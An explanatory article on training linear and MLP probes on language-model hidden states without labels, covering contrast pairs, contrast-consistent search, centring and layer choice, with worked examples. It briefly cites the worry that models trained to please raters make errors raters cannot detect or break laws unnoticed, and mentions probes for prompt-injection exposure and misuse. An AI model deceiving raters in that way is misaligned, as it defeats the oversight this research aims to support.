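# Label-free probes: training linear and MLP classifiers on language-model hidden states without labelled data

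## Hidden states, prompts and probes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. With little extra work, it can also sort texts into two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, contracts with and without an audit clause, or true and false statements. The usual way is to ask the model in words and compare the scores it gives to the two possible answers. Another way is to fit a small classifier, called a probe, to the numbers the model computes before it answers. Researchers normally train probes on examples that people have labelled. A label-free probe is trained without such labels, for instance by using the fact that "positive" and "negative" cannot both be right for the same review.

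### From text to hidden states

Nearly all large language models are transformers, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced and tested on machine translation. A transformer first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), layer $\ell$ updates the vector of one token like this:

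$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The vector $h_\ell$ is the token's hidden state at layer $\ell$. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so the hidden state is a running sum of the layers' contributions.

The number and size of the hidden states depend on the model. The smallest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and the largest has 96 layers and vectors of 12,288 numbers. In a mid-sized version with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, a 20-token prompt produces 640 hidden states, and a probe typically takes one or two of them as input.

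The choice usually falls on the last token. In models that generate text, attention runs only backwards, so a token's hidden state depends on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's state can draw on the whole prompt, and it is also, as Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, point out, the state from which the model produces the next token. (Some models in this literature, such as DeBERTa, are encoders, in which attention runs in both directions. They do not generate text, but a probe can read their hidden states all the same.)

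The final hidden layer is the last of the stack, layer $L$. To get from there to a prediction, the model rescales the last token's hidden state (layer normalisation, written LN) and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per possible next token. A function called softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which makes them probabilities:

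$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$$

### Classifying with a prompt

Take the review "I loved this movie.", which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, use as an example. To classify it by prompting, one wraps it in a request such as: "Here is a film review: I loved this movie. Is it positive or negative? The review is". The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and one looks up two of them. Suppose "positive" gets 0.30 and "negative" 0.05. The other 0.65 goes to words like "very" and "a", and the comparison ignores it. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, use the difference of the logarithms as a score:

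$$s = \log p(\text{positive}) - \log p(\text{negative})$$

Here the value is about 1.8, which is above zero, so the classification is "positive". When an answer word spans several tokens, Burns and colleagues average the log-probabilities of those tokens.

This is zero-shot prompting, in which the prompt describes the task and contains no solved examples. A few-shot prompt puts solved examples before the review to be classified, such as "The plot made no sense" with the answer "negative" and "A joy from start to finish" with the answer "positive". The terms follow *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which presented GPT-3 and typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit in the model's 2,048-token context window. For two-class tasks, the paper gave the options meaningful names, such as "True" and "False" instead of 0 and 1. Neither kind of prompting changes the model's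 weights, but a few-shot prompt contains labels, usually supplied by a person, so a method that builds on such a prompt is not entirely label-free.

Models often lean towards one answer word whatever the review, and calibrated prompting corrects for this by moving the threshold away from zero.

### Linear and MLP probes

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the entries of a hidden state $h$, adds a constant, and squeezes the result into a probability:

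$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training sets only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. For example, a toy hidden state of three numbers, $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$, with weights $w = (1, 0.5, -2)$ and $b = 0.3$, gives a sum of 0.8 and a probability of 0.69. If a high probability means "positive", the probe classifies the review as positive, without great confidence.

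Training with labels goes as follows. One runs a few hundred reviews through the language model, stores one hidden state for each, and attaches the true label $y$, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. An optimiser then adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the average cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

$$-\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

For the toy review, the loss is 0.37 if the true label is "positive" and 1.17 if it is "negative", so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Training does not change the language model. For a linear probe, training is a convex problem, so any local minimum the optimiser finds is also a global one. Ding and Zhang, like many others, add a penalty on large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples can easily fit chance patterns in the sample.

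The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a small neural network in its own right. An MLP probe with two hidden layers computes

$$a_1 = g(W_1 h + b_1), \quad a_2 = g(W_2 a_1 + b_2), \quad p = \sigma(w_3 \cdot a_2 + b_3)$$

where $g$ is a fixed curve, such as tanh, that acts on each entry. (These "hidden layers" belong to the probe and have nothing to do with the language model's own.) Without $g$ the three steps would collapse into a single weighted sum. With it, the probe can draw curved boundaries. Imagine that one entry of the hidden state records whether a review's wording is warm and another whether the review is ironic. Warm and sincere is positive, cold and ironic is positive, and the other two combinations are negative. No weighted sum of the two entries gets all four cases right, and a small MLP does. Scoville, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way*, use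 two hidden layers, the second half as wide as the first, on film reviews and legal texts.

An MLP probe is trained on labelled data with the same loss as a linear probe, but the problem is no longer convex, so different random starting weights can lead to different probes. The MLP also has far more parameters. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe has 4,097, while an MLP with hidden layers of 512 and 256 units has about 2.2 million.

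The main argument against MLP probes is their size. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews a test by Hewitt and Liang, who trained probes on randomly assigned labels, a task that a probe can only solve by memorising. Linear probes did much worse on the random labels than on the real ones. Non-linear probes showed a smaller gap, so some of their accuracy may have come from memorising and not from the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang worked with properties of single words, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply the test to whole sentences.

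An MLP probe's extra flexibility may not help much. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained several kinds of probe, including an MLP, on labelled true and false statements and tested them on the negated versions. From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the differences between kinds of probe became negligible. Linear and MLP probes both separated true from false perfectly on Llama-3.1-8B but did hardly better than guessing on a copy with random weights, so neither type of probe was creating the distinction by itself, at least on that dataset.

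Probes were first used to study networks. Belinkov traces the idea to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word vectors to find out which grammatical and semantic properties the vectors held. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, then proposed probes as a general tool for analysing deep networks, and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a model. In ResNet-50, one of the image classifiers they studied, the error of a linear probe fell almost steadily from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. Deeper layers cannot hold more information about an image than the image itself, so the error must fall because the layers rearrange the information into a form that a weighted sum can use. The same is true when a language model processes a film review. A good linear probe shows that the class is easy to read off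 the hidden state, but not that the model uses it, a limitation Belinkov stresses. Alain and Bengio used the probe's predictions only to measure the network, whereas people who use label-free probes usually want the predictions themselves.

### Contrast pairs

Most label-free methods do not work on the review alone. They work on a contrast pair: the same input completed once with each of the two possible answers. For the review, the pair is

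- $x^+$: Here is a film review: I loved this movie. Is it positive or negative? The review is **positive**
- $x^-$: Here is a film review: I loved this movie. Is it positive or negative? The review is **negative**

Each question is written as two texts, $x^+$ and $x^-$, that end in mutually exclusive answers, such as "yes" and "no". One text is right and the other wrong, but writing them doesn't require knowing which. The model processes each text separately, so this takes two passes instead of the one needed for a plain prompt. The hidden states at the last tokens of the two texts are $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$. The last token of each text is the answer, whereas a plain prompt ends just before the answer.

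The two hidden states differ because one text ends in "positive" and the other in "negative", and because only one of the texts is correct. The first difference is probably much larger, but it doesn't help identify the correct text because it is the same for every review. Centring removes it by subtracting the mean hidden state of all "positive" completions from each "positive" one, and likewise for the "negative" completions. The remaining difference should depend more on which completion is correct.

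### Scores and the supervised ceiling

Papers on probes report three measures. To illustrate the first two, suppose 20 of 100 reviews are positive, and a classifier labels 25 as positive, 15 of them correctly.

- Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, here 15 positives and 70 negatives out of 100, or 85%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (15 of the 25 it called positive, 0.60) and recall (15 of the 20 that really were, 0.75), here 0.67.
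- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one; if two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives 0.6 and 0.2, three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75.

If 80 of 100 reviews are negative, a classifier that labels them all negative has an accuracy of 80% and an F1 of zero. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on the classification threshold, so a probe can have an excellent AUROC and still classify badly because its threshold is in the wrong place. Burns and colleagues report accuracy, Scoville and colleagues F1, and Bao and colleagues mostly AUROC, so comparing figures across their papers is risky.

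Each of these scores needs to be compared with a supervised ceiling, which is the score of a probe trained on true labels from the same data. Burns and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear probe that uses labels, on 60% of each of ten datasets and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy averaged 83.7% over five models. Scoville and colleagues trained on half of their test data and scored the other half. On CUAD, a collection of contract-reading tasks, the ceiling with hidden states from Mistral-7B was an F1 of 95.3 out of 100. A probe trained only on the six labelled examples in each prompt reached 80.2.

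So the supervised ceiling depends on the number of labels, and it is at best a rough bound, because a labelled probe can overfit and a different kind of probe might beat it. Belinkov mentions other upper bounds in use, such as human performance or a separate model built to do the task from the raw text. Those indicate how hard the task is, while the supervised ceiling estimates how much a probe can extract from these particular hidden states.

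### Why do without labels

The most obvious reason to train probes without labels is money. Labelling contracts takes a lawyer, whereas anyone can label a film review. Experts annotated the contract dataset CUAD, and Scoville and colleagues at the legal software company Casetext drew 38 tasks from it, each with its own question about a clause. A firm with a new question would have to pay for a new set of labels.

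The other reason is that people may be unable to judge the answer. Burns and colleagues argue that a model trained to imitate people picks up their misconceptions, and that one trained to please human raters may produce errors the raters cannot detect. Canavan and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as models take on harder work, and give the example of an AI system that breaks the law in ways no human would notice. A probe trained on mistaken labels would have the same problem, since it would learn to predict the labeller's opinion. Testing a probe also requires labels, so the evidence for label-free probes comes from tasks like film reviews, where labels exist and researchers withhold them during training.

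Zero-shot prompting needs no labels either, so a label-free probe is useful only if its answers sometimes differ from the prompted ones. Probes and prompts do sometimes disagree. Ding and Zhang gave eight models 80 causal questions set in worlds that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right 35% to 53% of the time, while a linear probe on their hidden states was right at least 96.9% of the time. This shows that hidden states can contain an answer the output lacks, but the probe was trained on labels from other questions, so it is still unclear whether the answer could be found without labels.

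Label-free probing methods fall into a few families. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), from Burns and colleagues, trains a probe to give the two members of each contrast pair confident probabilities that sum to one. Contrastive PCA classifies by the direction in which the differences within pairs vary most. Glia, from Scoville and colleagues, trains several MLP probes with an entropy term and a confidence term and keeps the most confident probe. Other methods use ordinary supervised training with substitute labels, which may be pseudo-labels from the model itself or true labels from an easier task.

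## What a prompt reads and what a probe reads

A prompt and a linear probe both classify by taking a weighted sum of the entries of a hidden state and checking which side of a threshold it falls on. They differ in where the weights come from and, for most label-free probes, in which token's hidden state they use.

### Prompting as a linear readout

The prompting score is $s = \log p(\text{positive}) - \log p(\text{negative})$. Write $\tilde h = \text{LN}(h_L)$ for the normalised final hidden state, and $w_{\text{pos}}$ and $w_{\text{neg}}$ for the rows of $W_U$ that belong to the two answer words. Softmax divides both exponentiated scores by the same total $Z$, so $\log Z$ cancels:

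$$s = (w_{\text{pos}} \cdot \tilde h - \log Z) - (w_{\text{neg}} \cdot \tilde h - \log Z) = (w_{\text{pos}} - w_{\text{neg}}) \cdot \tilde h$$

This is a linear probe with weights $w_{\text{pos}} - w_{\text{neg}}$ and a constant of zero. Nobody fitted those weights to film reviews. They are a by-product of training the model to predict text in general. (The formula assumes that each answer is a single token. With longer answers, the later tokens get their scores from later hidden states.)

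Llama and many other recent models normalise with RMSNorm, which divides the hidden state by a positive number and multiplies each entry by a fixed factor. The division can't change the sign of $s$, and one can fold the factors into the weights, so the prompted decision is also linear in the hidden state before normalisation.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a probe and a prompt can therefore disagree about the same hidden state because they use different directions. Suppose hidden states have only two entries, and leave out the normalisation. The row for "positive" is (1.5, 0.5) and the row for "negative" is (0.5, 0.5), so the prompt's direction is their difference, (1, 0). The second entry adds the same amount to both words' scores, so it cancels. The table compares this direction with (1, 1) on six reviews.

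| Review | True class | Hidden state | Score along (1, 0), the prompt | Score along (1, 1), a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | (6, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| B | positive | (5, 1) | 5 | 6 |
| C | positive | (3, 3) | 3 | 6 |
| D | negative | (4, −1) | 4 | 3 |
| E | negative | (2, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| F | negative | (1, 2) | 1 | 3 |

All six prompt scores are above zero, so the prompt classifies every review as positive and gets three right. A probe with weights (1, 1) and a constant of −4.5 gets all six right.

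### What a shifted threshold can repair

Calibrated prompting keeps the same direction but changes the threshold. Burns and colleagues' version counts a review as positive if $s > \gamma$, with $\gamma$ chosen so that half of the reviews come out positive. This requires a batch of reviews but no labels, and it raised their average prompted accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%.

In the example, any threshold $\gamma$ between 3 and 4 splits the reviews in half, and the prompt classifies four of them correctly. A threshold of 2.5 or 4.5 would classify five correctly, but knowing that requires labels. No threshold classifies all six correctly, because review D, which is negative, scores higher than review C, which is positive. The AUROC is 8/9 whatever the threshold.

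In general, a hidden state is the sum of a part along the prompt's direction and a part at right angles to it, and only the first part affects $s$. With hidden states of 4,096 numbers, a two-answer prompt uses one direction and ignores the other 4,095 dimensions. Calibration is enough if the prompt ranks the reviews well but leans towards one answer, but if it ranks them badly, only a new direction can help.

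Splitting the predictions in half also assumes that the classes are about equally common. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, so the assumption held. If only 20 of 100 reviews are positive, a rule that labels 50 of them positive makes at least 30 mistakes.

How much of a real model's error comes from the threshold and how much from the direction? Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, measured this for five models that listen to a recording and name the speaker's emotion, with four options. They compared the model's own answer with two classifiers trained on labels. One saw only the differences between the four options' scores, and the other was a linear probe on the whole hidden state at the same token. Some of their accuracies on the CREMA-D recordings, where guessing gives 25%, were:

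| Model | Own answer | Best linear rule on the four scores | Linear probe on the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 70.3% | 90.0% | 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 52.7% | 73.3% | 87.1% |
| Phi-4-MM | 27.9% | 35.4% | 72.2% |

Qwen2-Audio's shortfall comes mostly from poor use of informative scores, while Phi-4-MM's comes mostly from information that never reaches the scores. Across the ten model-dataset combinations, the probe beat the model's answers by 27.8 points on average. A better rule for choosing an answer from the scores could recover about 10 of those points, but the other 18 or so required the full hidden state. A label-free correction, which adds a fixed amount to each option's score to offset the model's bias toward some options, improved the answers in all ten cases, by 1 to 14 points.

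These proportions may not hold for text. Peng and Nuchged suggest that the audio part of such a model preserves tone of voice, but training rewards only what helps produce the target text, so the model need not encode emotion along the directions of the answer words. Language models have been trained on far more examples of "positive" or "negative" following a review.

The gap between probes and prompts can close during training. He et al. tested public checkpoints from throughout the training of the Pythia models on prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the next word should be "are" and not "is". By step 512, a linear probe on Pythia-6.9B's final hidden states could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, while the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. Later in training, the models' outputs caught up with the probes on several tasks. So on an easy, common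 task, a probe may reveal little about a fully trained model's knowledge that a prompt doesn't. A probe has more room to help when the answer words are unusual or the model has rarely had to state the answer.

### Before the answer or after it

An ordinary prompt ends just before the answer, so its last hidden state should hold whatever the model has computed about the likely answer, along with information about grammar and other possible continuations. If a probe reads this state, it has the same input as the model's output layer, so any difference in accuracy between probing and prompting comes from the weights and the threshold.

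Probes on contrast pairs read the answer token itself. This is necessary in a model that generates text, because the two members of a pair have identical text, and therefore identical hidden states, before that token.

At the answer token, the model predicts what comes next, perhaps a full stop. The hidden state there reflects which answer word was given. It can also reflect whether that word fits the review, since attention lets the model compare the two. This may help the model predict the rest of the text, but the training objective doesn't directly require it. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility that a model uses different features for predicting which answer comes next and for judging whether an answer already given is right.

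Ordinary prompting does not use the hidden state at the answer token. When a contrast-pair probe outperforms a prompt, the reason could be the direction the probe learns, the token position it uses, or the second pass through the model.

One experiment by Burns and colleagues comes close to separating these. They used Amazon product reviews, placed the label near the beginning of the text ("The following movie review expresses a positive sentiment:", then the review), and took the hidden state of the last token, far from the label. The model was DeBERTa, an encoder they had not trained to answer questions. A CCS probe reached 93.7%. A calibrated score from the model's outputs at the same token, comparing "positive" and "negative" in both members of the pair, reached only 71.6%. Both methods used the same position and number of passes, so the gain came from how the probe used the hidden state.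 But the result is from one dataset and an unusual kind of prompt, and a normal prompt would have been a stronger baseline.

A probe can also read the token after the answer. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on hidden states from layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, once at the answer and once at the full stop that followed it. The choice of token made little difference to CCS on most of the nine datasets. CCS scored 87% on film reviews and 93% on Amazon reviews at both tokens. But on SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 85% at the full stop and 71% at the answer. On a set of comparisons, it scored 91% at the full stop and 100% at the answer.

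Contrastive PCA was much more sensitive to token position. Its accuracy fell from 94% at the answer token to 53% at the full stop on Amazon reviews, and from 99% to 51% on statements about which country a city is in. The hidden states at the full stop still encoded the class, since the direction with the second-most variance classified 92% of the Amazon reviews and 97% of the city statements correctly. But contrastive PCA relies on the class accounting for the most variance, and at the full stop it no longer did. A probe trained with labels would have found the class easily.

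A trained probe is specific to the token position it was trained on. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that hidden states at other tokens have their own class means and spread, so a direction estimated at the last token may not work for them.

### Is the final layer the right one?

Scoville and colleagues use the final hidden layer for Glia because it "tends to be the most separable". They rely on Alain and Bengio, who found that linear probes improved with depth. But Alain and Bengio studied image classifiers, whose last layer has to make the classes linearly separable because the output is a linear classifier for those classes. A language model's last layer has to separate tens of thousands of possible next tokens, which does not similarly require it to keep information such as the presence of an audit clause easy to read. Scoville and colleagues do not report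 a comparison of layers for language models.

Burns and colleagues also used the last layer by default, "for simplicity", but in two of their six models, T5 and UnifiedQA, CCS did better in the middle of the network. Both models have an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the answer. The difference was largest when they put absurd questions and answers before the prompt, such as a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's prompted accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS fell almost as much on the decoder's hidden states, from 81.0% to 73.5%, but rose from 82.1% to 83.8% on the encoder's. The errors in the output seem to have been present in the hidden states closest to it. It is less clear that the false answers misled the model, since Burns and colleagues saw similar behaviour with correct answers in the prefix. The odd format may have been enough.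 The prefix did little harm to the other models' prompted accuracy.

Maiya and colleagues trained probes with and without labels at every layer, which makes theirs the most useful comparison for label-free probes. They used Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models on MT-Bench, where the task is to tell which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Probes trained with labels improved smoothly and nearly reached their best 40% to 50% of the way through the model. Label-free probes, which used contrastive PCA, stayed at an F1 of about 0.5 and then jumped to about 0.8 somewhere in the first half of the model, earlier in the larger models of a family. Both kinds stayed at their best through the last layer.

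Maiya and colleagues attribute the jump to salience. A probe trained with labels can pick out a weak feature, but contrastive PCA finds the class only once it becomes the largest difference between the two members of a pair. A middle layer that works well with labels might therefore fail without them, and choosing a layer that is too early is riskier than choosing one that is too late.

Several studies from 2026 compared layers, all with labelled probes:

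- *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found the best depth at around 70% in Qwen3 models and near 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3. Choosing the best layer, and the best point within it, gained up to 4 percentage points over the final layer.
- *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tested whether probes could tell when a model needs an outside tool. The middle layer beat the last in four of six models and lost in two, and the AUROC never differed by more than 0.03. Combining all layers was best every time.
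- *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) tried to detect false answers. The best layer in three Qwen3 models was typically 7 to 11 layers before the end, but it varied with the dataset.
- *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) looked for signs that a model had read text with planted instructions. The best depth differed widely across eight models, and in Qwen3.5-9B it was very early.

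Google DeepMind's probes for detecting misuse of Gemini also use a middle layer (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*).

The probes in these studies do well in the middle layers of the network, but the prompt's own direction, $w_{\text{pos}} - w_{\text{neg}}$, probably would not. In *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026), linear probes on three text classification datasets were most accurate in a model's early to middle layers, while the hidden states lined up with the output rows of the correct answers only in the last few. So applying the prompt's direction to a middle layer, a technique known as the logit lens, can give poor results even when the class is easy to decode there. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) gives the same caution.

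On this evidence, the final layer is a reasonable default. It is often not the best layer, but it is usually a few points worse at most, and standard software makes it easy to extract. Using it by default also avoids having to choose a layer, which is awkward without labels. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* recommends choosing the layer on a small labelled set, but a method that does so is no longer label-free. Burns and colleagues chose between encoder and decoder without labels, by taking whichever generally gave the lower CCS loss. The case for an earlier layer is strongest when there is reason to suspect that the model's output is wrong, because the last layers are the most closely tied to that output.

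### Decodable and used

An accurate probe shows that the class is decodable from the hidden states, but not that the model uses it to answer. To test for use, one changes the hidden state and looks at what happens to the output. Maiya and colleagues took the direction $p$ that a probe had found and removed it from the last token's hidden state after every layer:

$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot p}{p \cdot p}\, p$$

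They then prompted the models for their judgements on MT-Bench as usual. If the models had depended on this direction, their judgements should have got worse. The F1 score changed by −0.01 to +0.03 across five models, whether or not the probe was trained with labels.

Peng and Nuchged replaced information instead of deleting it. They paired recordings in which the same speaker said the same words with different emotions, and copied part of one recording's hidden state into the other's. When they copied the four directions that belong to the answer words, the model changed its answer 2 to 36 percentage points more often than when they copied four random directions. Copying four directions that a probe had found outside those four added at most 2 points, even though emotion could be decoded from them.

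Both results suggest that probes can find information that has little influence on the answer, but they don't prove that the information is unused. A model may store the same distinction in many directions, so that removing one makes no difference. Maiya and colleagues took their directions from the answer token and removed them at the end of an ordinary prompt, where the model may use other features. The effect can also depend on the layer. In Qwen2-Audio, the only model that Peng and Nuchged tested at several layers, copying the outside directions had the most effect at layer 20, where it moved the scores towards the copied emotion, but usually not far enough to change the answer.

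A probe trained for accuracy may also find the wrong direction to remove or replace. It finds the direction that best separates two classes, which Schouten and Bloem distinguish from the direction in which a hidden state would have to move for the model to treat it as the other class. The two coincide only if the other features in the hidden state don't interfere. In the six-review example, the average positive review is at (4.7, 1.3) and the average negative one at (2.3, 0.7), so the classes differ mostly in the first entry. Yet the direction that separates them perfectly is (1, 1), because it cancels the variation among reviews within each class.

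An accurate probe is useful for sorting contracts whether or not the model relies on the same information. But showing that a probe reveals what a model believes requires evidence about how the model uses that information, as well as high accuracy.

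## Training a probe to be consistent and confident

A supervised probe learns by comparing its probabilities with true labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) has no labels, so it compares the probe's two probabilities for the same review. If the completion "positive" is right with probability 0.9, "negative" should be right with probability 0.1. CCS trains the weights to make the two probabilities add up to one and be far apart, on average over all the reviews.

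### The procedure

Burns and colleagues train and use a CCS probe as follows:

1. Write every review as a contrast pair, $x^+$ and $x^-$. They used 600 training examples from most datasets, each in 8 to 13 different prompt wordings.
2. Run both texts through the language model and store the hidden state of each one's last token.
3. Centre the "positive" and "negative" hidden states, with separate means for each prompt wording. They also rescale the hidden states, which they consider less essential.
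4. Set up a linear probe $p = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde\phi + b)$, where $\tilde\phi$ is a centred hidden state and the weights $\theta$ start at random values.
5. Adjust $\theta$ and $b$ over 1,000 passes through the data to reduce the CCS loss.
6. Do this from ten random starts and keep the probe with the lowest loss.
7. Classify each review by averaging the probe's two verdicts on it.

The CCS loss for one pair, with probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, has two terms:

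$$L = \underbrace{\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p^+, p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

Training minimises the average of $L$ over all pairs. Nothing in the formula refers to a label.

### The loss worked by hand

Suppose the probe gives a pair the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2. They add up to 1.1 rather than 1, so the consistency loss is $(1.1 - 1)^2 = 0.01$. The smaller probability is 0.2, so the confidence loss is $0.2^2 = 0.04$ and the total loss is 0.05. The table gives the loss for this and other pairs. Its last column uses a corrected version of the loss, explained below.

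| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total | Total, symmetrised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Either term alone has a useless solution. The pair (0.5, 0.5) has no consistency loss, and a probe whose weights are all zero produces it for every review. The pair (0, 0) has no confidence loss, and a probe with a very negative constant $b$ can get arbitrarily close to it. With both terms, only (1, 0) and (0, 1) bring the loss to zero. Since the loss is the same for both, we need another way to determine which side of the probe means "positive".

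The original loss also favours low probabilities. The pairs (0.9, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.1) are equally far apart and equally inconsistent, since one adds up to 1.1 and the other to 0.9. Yet the first has more than twice the loss of the second, because the confidence term rewards probabilities near 0 and ignores those near 1. A probe that had to give the same probability $k$ to everything would have a loss of

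$$(2k - 1)^2 + k^2 = 5k^2 - 4k + 1$$

which is smallest at $k = 0.4$ and not at 0.5. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, see no reason to want this bias and propose a symmetrised confidence loss:

$$\min(p^+,\; p^-,\; 1 - p^+,\; 1 - p^-)^2$$

With the modified loss, (0.9, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.1) have the same loss, and so do (0.4, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.6). *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect false statements in model outputs, still uses the original loss for CCS and keeps the random start with the lowest loss.

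### The averaged prediction

A trained probe gives two estimates of the probability that a review is positive, $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$. Burns and colleagues average them:

$$\tilde p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p^+ + (1 - p^-)\right]$$

For the pair (0.9, 0.2) the average is 0.85. It exceeds 0.5 exactly when $p^+$ is larger than $p^-$. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out that this simplifies further. The sigmoid always rises, so $p^+ > p^-$ means the same as

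$$\theta \cdot \left(\tilde\phi(x^+) - \tilde\phi(x^-)\right) > 0$$

The constant $b$ cancels, so the classification depends on the hidden states only through their difference. A shift in $b$ moves both probabilities in the same direction without changing which is larger, so the bias towards low probabilities probably distorts the probabilities more than the classifications.

A CCS probe can classify well even when its probabilities are poor. For example, the probability pairs (0.99, 0.01), (0.52, 0.49) and (0.9, 0.8) all give the same classification. Fry and colleagues trained CCS on UnifiedQA's hidden states for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The probe's outputs looked much more confident on the encoder's hidden states than on the decoder's, but its accuracy was 52.3% with the encoder and 97.8% with the decoder. Fry and colleagues advise against treating CCS outputs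 as probabilities.

### What centring guarantees

Without centring, a probe could reach a loss of almost zero by detecting the answer word. It would give every "positive" completion a probability near 1 and every "negative" completion a probability near 0, and so classify every review as positive.

Centring makes this impossible for a linear probe. Each group of centred hidden states adds up to zero, so the differences within pairs do too, and so do their weighted sums:

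$$\sum_i \theta \cdot \left(\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)\right) = 0$$

The sign of each term in this sum determines how the probe classifies one review. Numbers that add up to zero can't all be positive or all be negative, so the training reviews can't all end up on one side. The split can still be uneven. For example, nine differences of +1 and one of −9 add up to zero and divide ten reviews nine to one. Calibrated prompting, by contrast, forces an even split. An MLP probe could still put every review on one side, because two groups with the same mean can differ in other ways, such as their spread, and a curved boundary can separate them by those differences.

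For example, suppose each hidden state has two entries. The first is 10 after the word "positive" and −10 after "negative". The second is 1 if the completion is correct and −1 if it is not. With three positive reviews and one negative, the mean hidden state is (10, 0.5) for the "positive" completions and (−10, −0.5) for the "negative" ones. Subtracting each group's mean makes the first entry zero everywhere. In the second entry, the differences between the "positive" and "negative" completions are then 1, 1, 1 and −3. Their signs classify all four reviews correctly, although the classes are unbalanced.

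If all four reviews are positive, however, the means are (10, 1) and (−10, −1), and centring leaves only zeros because it removes the class along with the answer word. Canavan and colleagues therefore expected real probes to fail on one-sided training sets, and tested this prediction with Llama 3.1 8B on solutions to school maths problems. A CCS probe trained only on correct solutions was much worse at ranking new solutions than one trained on a balanced set. But they were surprised to find that a probe trained only on incorrect solutions did as well as the balanced one or better. Perhaps real hidden states encode how wrong a solution is, and incorrect solutions vary more in this than correct ones, so some useful variation survives centring.

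They also trained probes to tell malicious shell commands from safe ones. When 99% or 100% of the training commands were safe, the AUROC of CCS never exceeded 0.75. This weakness matters for a label-free method because it is hard to check how balanced the training set is without labels.

### Different starts, different probes

Training a linear probe on labels is a convex problem, so the random start hardly matters, but the CCS loss is not convex. Reversing the sign of every weight turns a probe that gives (1, 0) into one that gives (0, 1), which has the same loss. The all-zero probe is halfway between them and has a higher loss, 0.25.

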